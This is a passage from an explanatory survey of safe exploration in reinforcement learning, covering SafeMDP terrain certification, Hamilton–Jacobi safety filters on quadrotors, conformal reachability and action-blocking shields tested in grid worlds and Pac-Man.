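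It also needs a Lipschitz constant, L, which is an upper limit on how much the score can change per metre. If a state's score is at least l, a state d metres away has a score of at least l − L·d. The agent can use this bound to certify states as safe without visiting them.

The agent accepts a new state only if it meets three conditions. The state must be certified, the agent must be able to reach it in one step from a state it has already accepted, and the agent must be able to return to the accepted states by a path that stays within certified ones.

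Suppose the score is the firmness of the ground, the threshold is 5, and L is 2 per metre. The rover has accepted only square A, where the interval for the score runs from 9.5 to 10.5. Squares B, C and D lie 1, 2 and 3 metres to the east. Square E lies 1 metre to the north, at the foot of a ledge that the rover can drive down but not up.

| Square | Lowest possible score | One step from A? | Certified way back? | Accepted? |
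|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 5.5 | No | Yes | Not yet |
| D | 3.5 | No | Yes | No |
| E | 7.5 | Yes | No | No |

E is firm enough to drive on, but the rover would be stuck there. D is too far from A for the measurement at A to be useful in judging it. The rover can enter B and has a reason to, because a high score at B could certify D, which is only 2 metres from B. Turchetta and colleagues call such a state an expander. The agent takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest interval.

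If the measurement at B narrows B's interval to between 9.2 and 10, D's lowest possible score becomes 9.2 − 4 = 5.2, which is above the threshold. The rover now accepts C, because C is one step from B, and it can accept D in the next round. If B's lower limit had been 8.9 instead, D would have stayed uncertified until the rover measured C. The set of accepted states grows in this way until no measurement would enlarge it.

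Turchetta and colleagues prove that if their assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of failure, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds all the states it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee covers the whole of exploration, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level applies to each plan. The agent must start with a set of states that it knows to be safe and can travel between, though a single state where it can stay put is enough.

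They tested SafeMDP in the same region of Mars, on an area of 120 by 70 metres with 1-metre squares. They assumed the rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and set the slope threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. The area had a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.

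Removing any one part of the algorithm made it much worse. A rover that obeyed the slope limit but did not check for a way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover without the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A third rover kept both conditions but always measured wherever uncertainty was highest, without regard to expanders. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area, because many of its measurements could not extend the accepted set.

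### If the smoothness bound is wrong

Every certificate depends on L. Suppose the designers set L to 2, but the firmness of the ground can really change by 5 per metre. With a score of 9.5 at A, the rover would certify a score of at least 7.5 at B, when the true score could be as low as 4.5. It could then drive onto unsafe ground, and no measurement at A would reveal the error. If the designers instead set L to 5 when the true value is 2, the rover can certify only ground within 0.9 metres of A. The next square is 1 metre away, so the rover never moves.

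SafeMDP's proof needs a second smoothness bound, B, which limits a quantity called the RKHS norm. This is a single number for how large and how rough the whole score function is, as judged by the Gaussian process's own measure of similarity. It helps determine how wide the intervals must be. They extend √β standard deviations either side of the best estimate, and the proof sets

β = 2B + 300·g·log³(t/δ)

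after t measurements, where g measures how much that many measurements can reveal.

These intervals are so wide that the rover would hardly get anywhere. Even if one ignores B and sets g to 1, the interval after one measurement extends 90 standard deviations each way for δ = 0.05. In the Mars test, Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, or 1.4 standard deviations each way, and certified states directly from the Gaussian process's intervals, using L only to choose expanders. The rover's success shows that looser settings can work on real terrain, but the theorem does not cover the settings used in the test.

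SafeOpt, the method that SafeMDP extends, tunes settings, such as those of a robot's controller, and tries only those it has certified as safe. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) wrote that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the proven confidence intervals with a rule of thumb and so had lost its guarantee. They demonstrated that the true function can then leave the intervals even in fairly easy cases.

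Narrower intervals with a valid proof exist, but they still require a bound on the RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that too low a bound led to significant safety violations in their experiments. They know of no way to derive a correct bound from what engineers usually know about a machine. Their algorithm bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise, which an engineer may be able to get from physics or a detailed simulation. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose what to try next, so an error in the Gaussian process wastes time without causing an accident.

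One could also estimate the smoothness from data, but a function fitted to a few measurements usually looks smoother than the true one because it leaves out bumps that nobody has measured. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that deliberately overestimates the norm and has a safety guarantee. According to the paper, estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult, so switching from one bound to the other does not remove the problem.

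### Faster calculations

The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance. The agent keeps a few running totals for each square, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares, so an update takes the same time however long the agent has been exploring.

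Their algorithm keeps SafeMDP's three conditions and needs a known Lipschitz constant, but not a bound on the RKHS norm. On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain where one sixth of the squares were unsafe, it explored in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while an older Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and had one violation.

Murali and colleagues also report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. The comparison is hard to interpret because the grid has only 1,600 squares, so the first number cannot be a count of different squares. Their faster method averages over nearby squares, which have different scores, so more measurements cannot remove all of its error. The intervals are therefore wider, and the agent needs more rounds of measurement to certify the same ground. The faster method is a good choice if computing is the bottleneck,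 but if a rover takes minutes to drive to each measurement, waiting ten seconds for the calculation might be better.

### When the wheels slip

SafeMDP assumes that the rover always reaches the square it chose. On sand or ice, it might slide into an unsafe square next to it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to moves with random outcomes whose probabilities the agent knows.

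They changed both the return condition and the arrival condition. A state counts as returnable if the agent can get back to the accepted set with probability 1, whatever slips occur. The algorithm first keeps every certified state where some action has a chance of making progress towards the accepted set and no chance of leaving the certified states. A slip could still take the agent from one of these to a certified state with no way back, so the algorithm repeats the test with only the remaining states allowed, until it removes no more. From any state that remains, the agent always has some chance of reaching the accepted set and no chance of leaving the remaining states. In a finite grid, it is therefore certain to reach the accepted set eventually, by the same argument that showed the random walker was certain to reach its hazard.

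For arrival, the agent may attempt a move only if *every* square where it might end up is returnable. These conditions allow no risk from slipping, so the number of visits does not matter, and a list of safe states is enough even though the moves are random. The soft sand in the earlier example would fail because each crossing has some chance of trapping the rover.

Shinde and colleagues simulated very slippery ground, where the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally to one side or the other. Over 80 trials on eight maps, the new method reached the goal every time without a violation. A method that ignored the randomness reached it in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%, even though it could check each intended square and replan before moving.

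The advantage was smaller when the robot could be at any point on the map rather than only on grid squares. Computing the returnable set is impractical in that setting, so the method kept the arrival condition but dropped the guarantee of return. It violated safety in 6.8% of runs and reached the goal in 70%, while the method that ignored randomness violated safety in 50% and reached the goal in 42%. A variant that relaxed its intervals whenever it ran out of places to go reached the goal in 88% of runs and violated safety in 9.9%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process. If the model assumes that scores stay similar over too long a distance, it certifies ground that it should not.

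They also used the method for a robot arm that had to push its way between containers of unknown weight without tipping any too far. They treated uncertainty about the containers as randomness in the arm's moves. When they assumed slightly more randomness, the share of trials in which a container tipped too far fell from 3.6% to zero, but the share in which the arm reached the other side also fell, from 82% to 76%.

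### Practising on a lower rope

All of these methods learn about a dangerous place from places close to it, but the best evidence may come from somewhere far away that works in the same way. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. A sensible person would prepare for such a walk by first practising on a similar rope a few feet above the ground.

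Their algorithm does not need the transition probabilities in advance, but the designers must tell it which situations are analogous. For any two state-action pairs, they specify which outcomes correspond and how much the probabilities of those outcomes can differ. A step forward from the middle of the low rope corresponds to a step forward from the middle of the high one, and if the ropes behave identically, the difference is zero. Each practice step on the low rope is then also evidence about the high one. The designers' judgement replaces the smoothness bound and can be wrong in the same way. If wind sways the high rope but not the low one, the agent will overestimate its chances of crossing safely.

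To be sure that an action is safe, the agent has to know all of the action's possible outcomes, including rare ones. No finite number of attempts can rule out an outcome of arbitrarily small probability, so Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, where τ is known. If τ is 5%, an outcome that has not occurred in 90 attempts is probably impossible, because a possible one would have less than a 1% chance of not occurring in any of them.

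The agent accepts an action once it knows a way back from every outcome. It therefore needs analogues it can practise safely for the whole return path, not only for the first step. For example, the tightrope walker has to learn to turn around on the low rope before stepping onto the high one.

The resulting guarantee limits the total risk over training, however long training lasts, not just the risk per step. The algorithm also explores efficiently, because it practises only what it needs for its intended route.

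They tested it in a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous squares, where the agent had to jump from one island to the next, with partly random results. Their method entered no dangerous states. Three methods without safety constraints had access to the same analogies but entered an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 dangerous states. The average of 85 came from a method that explores only where it expects to find reward, and the average of 5,016 came from R-MAX.

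## A quadrotor kept inside a computed safe set

The Mars rover could stop on any square it had accepted, but a machine with momentum, like the car speeding towards a pedestrian, may be unable to stop in time. If engineers know roughly how the machine moves, they can calculate in advance which combinations of position and speed make a crash unavoidable.

A vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. If it is heading for a wall at 3 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², it needs 2.25 m. At 2 m from the wall, it will hit the wall at 1 m/s even if it brakes fully at once.

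Now suppose a learning program drives the vehicle, and a safety system checks on it every 0.1 s. Just after a check, a random command may accelerate the vehicle at 2 m/s² until the next check. The vehicle then covers 0.31 m, reaches 3.2 m/s and needs another 2.56 m to stop, so the safety system must override the program at about 2.87 m. With thirty checks a second, 2.45 m would be enough.

### Working backwards from the hazard

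The backward reachable set of a hazard contains every state from which no control strategy is guaranteed to avoid the hazard. The computation starts with the hazard and repeatedly adds every state from which, whatever command the controller gives, some disturbance could push the system into the set within one short time step. It stops when no new states qualify. The states outside the backward reachable set form the safe set.

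When the vehicle is moving at 3 m/s, every position within 1.25 m of the wall counts as unsafe if we look half a second ahead. That distance grows to 2 m if we look one second ahead, and to 2.25 m at 1.5 seconds. Looking further ahead doesn't increase it, because a braking vehicle has stopped by then.

"Disturbance" means everything the model leaves out, such as wind or worn brakes. The analysis assumes that the disturbance is limited in size and always takes the worst value within that limit. If wet ground might reduce the vehicle's braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the vehicle can count on only 1.5 m/s² and needs 3 m to stop. This approach is much more pessimistic than calculating probabilities, as was done for the random walker. If an adversary chose the walker's coin tosses, every square would be doomed, since four steps to the left lead to the hazard from any square.

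### A value for every state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this calculation for continuous motion by giving each state x a number V(x). The margin l(x) is positive in permitted states and negative in hazardous ones. In the braking example, it is the distance to the wall. V(x) is the smallest margin the system will have from x onwards if the controller gives the best commands and the disturbance is always the worst possible. The safe set is the set of states where V(x) is zero or more.

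Without disturbances, a vehicle heading for the wall at speed v from a distance z has a value of z − v²/4. At 3 m/s, this is 0.75 at a distance of 3 m, so the vehicle can stop with 0.75 m to spare. At 2 m it is −0.25, because the vehicle would need another 0.25 m to stop before the wall.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, find V by solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

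0 = min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) }.

Here u is the command, d is the disturbance, and f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes. The expression covers a period ending at time T. Only the present margin counts at T, so V(x, T) = l(x).

The first term keeps V from exceeding the current margin, since the smallest margin from now on cannot be larger than the current one. The term is zero when the system is as close to the hazard as it will ever get, for example when the vehicle is backing away from the wall.

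In the second term, the product ∂V/∂x · f(x, u, d) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The controller chooses u to maximize this rate, and the worst-case disturbance d minimizes it. For the vehicle at 3 m/s, accelerating at 2 m/s² reduces V by 6 m per second, and coasting reduces it by 3 m per second. Full braking keeps V constant, so it is the best command and the term is zero.

At least one of the two terms must be zero, and neither can be negative. A computer starts from V = l at time T and works backwards in small steps. As T grows, V converges inside the safe set, if there is one, and the converged V holds for all time.

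### Overriding the learner only at the boundary

Once V is known, the learner may give any command while V(x) is above zero. Otherwise the system gives the safe command, which is the u that achieves the maximum in the second term. This is a least-restrictive safety filter, a kind of shield that overrides the learner only at the last moment. It works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the state.

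The filter needs to act only at the boundary because a continuous trajectory must cross the boundary to leave the safe set. A real controller checks at intervals, so it has to act slightly earlier, as at 2.87 m in the braking example. If the model were right, any command that stopped V from falling at the boundary would be enough. Fisac and colleagues use the command that raises V fastest, which leaves some margin for model error.

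They tested the filter on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, in a room where cameras tracked its position. A reinforcement learning algorithm had to learn how much thrust to apply to make it hover alternately at 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor. The safety model treated the quadrotor as a point with a height and a vertical speed, and allowed for an unknown acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

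Fisac and colleagues set all the learned controller's weights to zero and started it in mid-air, so the quadrotor began by falling. At the boundary of the safe set, the filter applied full thrust, and the quadrotor came to hover just above the floor. Control then switched repeatedly between the learned controller and the filter. About 40 seconds into the flight, the learned controller got the quadrotor to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target heights. The quadrotor never crashed, and after the first 60 seconds the filter took over only during fast descents.

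The overrides slowed learning because the algorithm was on-policy, like SARSA, and learned little about its own commands while the filter was in control. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues had addressed this problem in 2014, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by adding a penalty to the learner's objective that grows without limit as V approaches the boundary. They tested it on a simulated cart that had to swing up a pendulum without leaving a one-metre track. With the penalty, the learner needed fewer overrides and learned the task sooner.

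### Learning the size of the disturbance

The filter's usefulness depends largely on the disturbance limit. A cautious limit produces a small safe set and may leave the learner unable to practise its task. The thesis *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* used fixed limits, including for a quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how that vehicle moved.

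Gillula and Tomlin (2012), in *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, replaced the fixed limit with one that the system learned in flight. The limit could differ from state to state, and the system periodically recomputed the safe set from it. Their quadrotor stayed safe while learning an altitude controller that outperformed one they had tuned by hand.

Akametalu and colleagues gave this updating a statistical basis. At each moment, the system calculates the disturbance by subtracting the acceleration its model predicts from the acceleration it measures. A Gaussian process, the method SafeMDP used to estimate how safe the ground was, then estimates the disturbance at every height and speed. The system sets the new limits two standard deviations either side of the best estimate and solves for V again.

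In the braking example, measurements might show that wet ground reduces braking by at most 0.1 m/s² instead of 0.5. The vehicle would then need 2.37 m instead of 3 m to stop from 3 m/s, and the learner could use the extra 0.63 m.

In Fisac and colleagues' second flight, this went wrong at first. The quadrotor began with the cautious limit of 1.5 m/s². After 10 seconds it had enough data for a first estimate, and about two seconds later it switched to a new safe set, which was too large because the estimate rested on few measurements. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of what the new model allowed, and a second safety rule, described below, kept it away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the system computed a third safe set, between the first two in size. The quadrotor then went back to following its targets, and the second rule was not needed again.

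### When the model is wrong

The filter's guarantee depends on the disturbance limit being correct. Suppose the vehicle's braking can fall to 1 m/s², but the filter is designed for at least 1.5 m/s² and starts braking 3 m from the wall. The vehicle then hits the wall at 1.7 m/s while braking as hard as it can.

Akametalu and colleagues deliberately caused this failure on a real quadrotor by setting the initial limit ten times smaller than in their earlier flight. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice in a row.

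They then repeated the flight with a filter that checks the model during flight. The filter scores how close the measured disturbance is to the edge of the permitted range, from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. If the score is 0.1 or lower, the filter raises the lowest permitted value of V to the quadrotor's current value. In this flight the disturbance was outside the range from the start, so the filter kept shrinking the permitted region until the quadrotor reached the state with the highest computed value. The quadrotor stayed there until the system had computed a better model, and it did not crash.

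Shrinking the region can restore the guarantee because the model has to be right only on the region's boundary. Suppose the model omits ice within half a metre of the wall. A vehicle allowed to reach V = 0 can drive onto the ice and fail to stop. If the filter requires V to be at least 0.5, the vehicle always has enough room to stop half a metre from the wall, so it never reaches the ice and the model's error there doesn't matter. The proof needs only one boundary where the model is right, anywhere between V = 0 and the current value, and the filter doesn't have to identify it.

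Fisac and colleagues used a related rule. Their filter calculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the range the model allows, given all measurements so far, and takes over if this probability falls below a threshold. They tested the rule by switching on a fan on the floor about 45 seconds into a flight. The model allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², which had been ample in still air. The fan blew mainly sideways, but the quadrotor's efforts to stay level and in place disturbed its vertical motion. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the rule, but with it detected the mismatch and avoided the air near the fan for the rest of the flight.

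The theory does not guarantee this success, because the rule ensures only that the safe command will probably keep V from falling at the current state. A guarantee for all future time requires the disturbance limits to hold along an entire boundary, and limits that each hold with 95% probability may be much less likely to all hold at once. If 25 points were independent, all 25 limits would hold with a probability of only 28%. Disturbances at nearby points are correlated, which raises the joint probability, but that probability is hard to compute. Fisac and colleagues report that numerical methods could handle only about 25 points efficiently, and they used the local rule in flight because it is much faster.

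### How far the safe set can grow

A better model enlarges the safe set, which lets the system collect data that improves the model further. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies where this process ends. The paper assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, but that the agent does not know which one. For each state-action pair, the agent keeps a list of possible next states. A feasible zone is a set of these pairs for which every possible next state is permitted and has at least one action that forms a pair in the zone.

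To find the largest feasible zone, they give each combination a score G = γᴺ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and N is the number of steps until the first violation. G is 1 for a violation now, approaches 0 as the violation moves further away, and is exactly 0 if the agent can avoid one forever. In a permitted state,

G(x, u) = γ · max over x′ of min over u′ of G(x′, u′),

where x′ runs through the possible next states and u′ through the actions available there. As in the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation, the next state is the worst possible and the next action the best possible.

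The agent explores the whole zone and replaces each list of possible outcomes inside it with the outcome it observed. Outside the zone, it deletes possible outcomes that are too far from those it observed for similar states and actions. To decide what is too far, it uses a Lipschitz constant, here a limit on how much the next state can change when the current state or action changes slightly. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, so the agent repeats the process until neither the lists nor the zone changes.

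Yang and colleagues tested this on three simulated systems with no violations. The table compares the final zone with the largest one that perfect knowledge of the system would allow.

| System | Rounds of exploration | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a line, controlled by its acceleration | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle steering round an obstacle | 10 | 95.78% |

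The shortfall for the pendulum may mean that safe exploration can't go any further there, or it may come from a shortcut in the algorithm. Finding every outcome that the agent could rule out is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest safe zone of a policy, so the algorithm looks only for outcomes that are easy to rule out.

The results depend heavily on what the agent knows at the start. For the object on a line, the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. When Yang and colleagues had the agent assume 1.90, it still found the entire zone, but at 2.00 it found only 1.08%. The drop is probably so sharp because the object's position and speed were whole numbers. A limit of 2.00 allows the outcomes of neighbouring actions to be two units apart, which a limit of 1.90 rules out. The agent also began with exact knowledge of a small region around the object's resting state. When the researchers shrank that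 region to the resting state alone, exploration ended after one round with 0.04% of the zone.

### Why a grid becomes too large

Yang and colleagues' algorithm examines every combination of state and action, and the standard Hamilton–Jacobi method also stores V at every point of a grid. With 100 values per variable, the grid for a model with height and vertical speed has 10,000 points. Akametalu and colleagues added rotor speed, which brings the total to a million. A full description of a quadrotor needs 12 variables, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. That grid would have 10²⁴ points, and a computer that updated a billion of them per second would take about 32 million years to update each point once.

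Even a feasible calculation can be far too slow for a machine that has to respond to new measurements. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* mentions one that took three days.

If parts of a system hardly affect one another, engineers can analyse them separately. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) split a ten-variable quadrotor model into three parts, two with four variables each and one with two. With 100 values per variable, this reduces the number of grid points from 10²⁰ to about 200 million. They also start each update from the previous safe set instead of from scratch, and begin with a coarse grid that they refine later. These shortcuts keep the guarantee, although the resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary.

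A neural network can learn an approximation of V without a grid, but the approximation may be wrong in states that nobody has checked. At 3 m/s and 2.15 m from the wall, the braking vehicle's true value is −0.1. If the network overestimates this by 0.2 and outputs 0.1, the filter lets the learner carry on when a crash is already inevitable. An extra safety margin of 0.2 m would fix this only if the error never exceeded 0.2 m in any state, which tests on a sample of states cannot establish.

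Retraining can also take too long to be useful in flight. Shinde and colleagues describe methods that learn V in advance for a range of disturbance limits, so that the system can pick the version that matches its latest estimate. The designers then have to anticipate which quantity will change and by how much. Other methods build a similar value function into reinforcement learning itself, but Shinde and colleagues point out that these aim for a safe final policy and do not guarantee safety while the agent is learning.

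### Certifying a policy from samples

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) avoids the grid by working forwards from sampled starting states under one fixed policy. A neural network learns to predict the next state, and repeated predictions give a whole trajectory. The true trajectory will differ from it, so the method adds a margin of error around each predicted state. A starting state passes if no unsafe state lies within these margins over the whole period.

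They set the margins by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the system's dynamics or the network's accuracy. They run the policy 1,000 times and measure how far the true states are from the predictions. They choose margins wide enough that a new trajectory will stay within them at every step with at least 90% probability. One method divides the permitted 10% chance of failure equally among the steps, so for 50 steps each margin must hold with 99.8% probability. A second method weights the steps and scores each trajectory by its largest weighted error. It usually produced nearly the same result.

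Next, they check N new starting states. If m of them pass, their theorem puts the probability that a trajectory is safe at no less than

(m/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where α is the 10% chance of leaving the margins and δ covers the chance of an unrepresentative sample. They used N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the formula certifies a probability of only about 83%. To certify 99%, one could set α to 0.004 and δ to 0.001, but this would require about 150,000 starting states.

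The theorem also assumes that the 90% applies to every starting state, but the method uses standard conformal prediction, which ensures it only on average. The margins could be much less reliable for some starting states, possibly those closest to danger.

Their algorithm, ReCORS, trains a policy to collect reward while keeping the margins narrow and away from unsafe states. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, ReCORS certified safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the policies from five earlier methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In some tests with simulated quadrotors, two of the earlier methods matched ReCORS's certified period, but only because their quadrotors had learned to stay almost where they were. Those quadrotors earned hardly any reward. One of the quadrotor simulations used a full 12-variable model, which has far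 too many variables for a grid.

The certificate applies only to the finished policy. To train the prediction network, ReCORS first collects trajectories with random actions, then collects more with each unfinished policy. Nothing blocks dangerous commands in either phase. This did no harm in simulation, but a real quadrotor would need some other protection while collecting the data.

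## Agents whose dangerous actions are blocked

Unlike ReCORS, a shield can also protect an agent during training, as the ban on stepping left did for the random walker and the safety filter did for the quadrotor. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield automatically for systems with a limited number of states and actions. Their method needs a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, but no knowledge of the rewards.

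### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

One of their examples is a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The controller isn't told how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, so it has to learn how to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

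The rule about the valve depends on how long the valve has been open or closed, so the water level alone is not enough to check it. An automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each new event, tracks this time. Its six states record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two, or at least three. The model of the tank divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre and lists which bands can follow each one under each valve setting. Combining the automaton with the model gives 600 states, plus one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the model excludes.

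The method treats this combined system as a game. The controller chooses the valve setting, and an opponent chooses the flow within the limits of the model. The controller loses if it ever breaks the rule. As in the quadrotor calculation, the algorithm works backwards from the states to avoid:

- Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the tank holds between 1 and 2 litres. Opening the valve breaks the three-second rule. Keeping it closed may take the level below 1 litre, which the model counts as empty. This state is lost.
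- If the valve has been closed for one second and the tank holds between 2 and 3 litres, the valve has to stay closed, and the opponent can drain a litre. That leads to the lost state above, so this state is lost too.
- If the valve has been open for three seconds and the tank holds between 3 and 4 litres, closing it may lead to a lost state, but leaving it open is safe. The shield therefore blocks "close" here and allows "open".

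The algorithm continues until it finds no more lost states. The shield then allows every action that cannot lead to a lost state. It stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the model allows some sequence of events after which the controller can no longer obey the rule. The guarantee covers only behaviour that the model allows, because any other behaviour counts as a win for the controller in the game. If a leak drained 2 litres per second, the shield would still let the controller close the valve at 5 litres, and the tank would be dry before the valve could open again.

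### Filtering choices or correcting them

In preemptive shielding, the shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so even a random exploratory action is safe. In post-posed shielding, the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. Post-posed shielding also works for a finished policy that wasn't designed for use with a shield.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the learning algorithm can either penalize the action the agent chose or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If the unsafe action is credited, the agent never learns to avoid it and may come to depend on the shield. A penalty discourages the action but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

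The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the one it took, so it learns more from each step.

### Grid worlds and a small Pac-Man maze

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on a 9-by-9 grid where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order without crashing into walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The robot used Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration and received a reward for finishing and a penalty for breaking a rule. Over 100 episodes, only the unshielded robots ever had a negative total reward in an episode. The shielded robot never broke a rule and tended to learn faster. A much larger penalty did not make up for the missing shield, since the unshielded robot that received it never reached the best score of the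 others.

On a 15-by-9 grid, the robot also had to avoid another robot that circled the centre. The shield prevented crashes in every case, but the shielded robot found the best path only if it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections. Otherwise, it settled on a worse path.

The 2018 version of the paper adds a Pac-Man maze of 18 by 5 squares with one ghost. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than seven seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze in every episode from the first, while an unshielded agent had to learn from being caught. In another test, a shielded car never hit a wall, but an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

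Computing the shields for the two grids took two seconds or less, but the researchers gave the program an exact model of each grid. The experiments therefore show what a shield can do with perfect information about the danger.

### When no action is certainly safe

With several ghosts, Pac-Man may have no move that is safe whatever the ghosts do. A shield that allows only moves guaranteed to be safe would then block every move. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, instead calculate how likely each move is to end in capture.

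Let r(s, h) be the lowest probability, under any policy, of entering a hazardous state within h steps of state s. It is 1 if s is itself hazardous, and r(s, 0) = 0 for every other state. If the agent first takes action a and then acts as safely as possible, its risk is

R(s, a, h) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · r(s′, h − 1),

where the sum covers all next states s′. The lowest risk from s is the smallest of these values:

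r(s, h) = min over a of R(s, a, h).

A computer can start from h = 0 and work up to any horizon. The shield then compares each action with the safest one and allows it if

δ · R(s, a, h) ≤ r(s, h).

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. If some action carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks every risky action.

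Suppose a delivery robot stands beside a corridor that forklifts use. Waiting for one step carries a 0.1% risk of a collision, and crossing carries a 1% risk. A fixed limit of 0.05% blocks both actions, so the robot has no permitted action. A limit of 0.5% allows only waiting, so the robot never delivers anything, and a forklift still has a 63% chance of hitting it within a thousand steps. A limit of 1% lets it cross, but a hundred crossings also carry a 63% chance of a collision, even though each one is within the limit.

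The relative rule always leaves the robot at least one action, because the safest action always passes. But with δ = 0.5 and a horizon of one step, the robot can still only wait. It can cross if δ is 0.1 or lower, but then nothing limits how often it crosses.

A longer horizon can make the relative rule looser. Suppose waiting is just as risky on the far side of the corridor. Over ten steps, the lowest risk is 1.0% if the robot waits first and 1.9% if it crosses first, so δ = 0.5 now allows crossing. Later risks that the robot cannot avoid make the two actions look more alike. With no limit on the horizon, both risks are 100% and the rule blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues found that the long-run risk in their own examples was often 100%, which is one reason they looked only ten steps ahead. They also lowered δ temporarily whenever the agent stopped making progress.

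### Pac-Man with up to four ghosts

Jansen and colleagues obtained the probabilities by observing how ghosts moved in small mazes, depending on roughly where Pac-Man was. They left the dots out of the safety model because they affect only the score. For one maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². Even so, computing the shield for their largest maze took almost six hours on one processor.

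The agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each step and 500 for being caught. The figures are averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
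| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends only when Pac-Man clears the maze or is caught, so every game the shielded agent lost was one in which the shield failed. In the smallest maze, the shield cut captures from 96% of games to 16%. In the largest, the ghosts caught Pac-Man in nearly every game with or without the shield, but the score still rose by about 470 points because the shielded agent collected more dots before it was caught.

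Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding Pac-Man. Pac-Man may also get surrounded because they compute the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the risks as if they were independent. If one ghost approaches from each end of a corridor, Pac-Man could escape either one by running the other way, so each risk looks low on its own.

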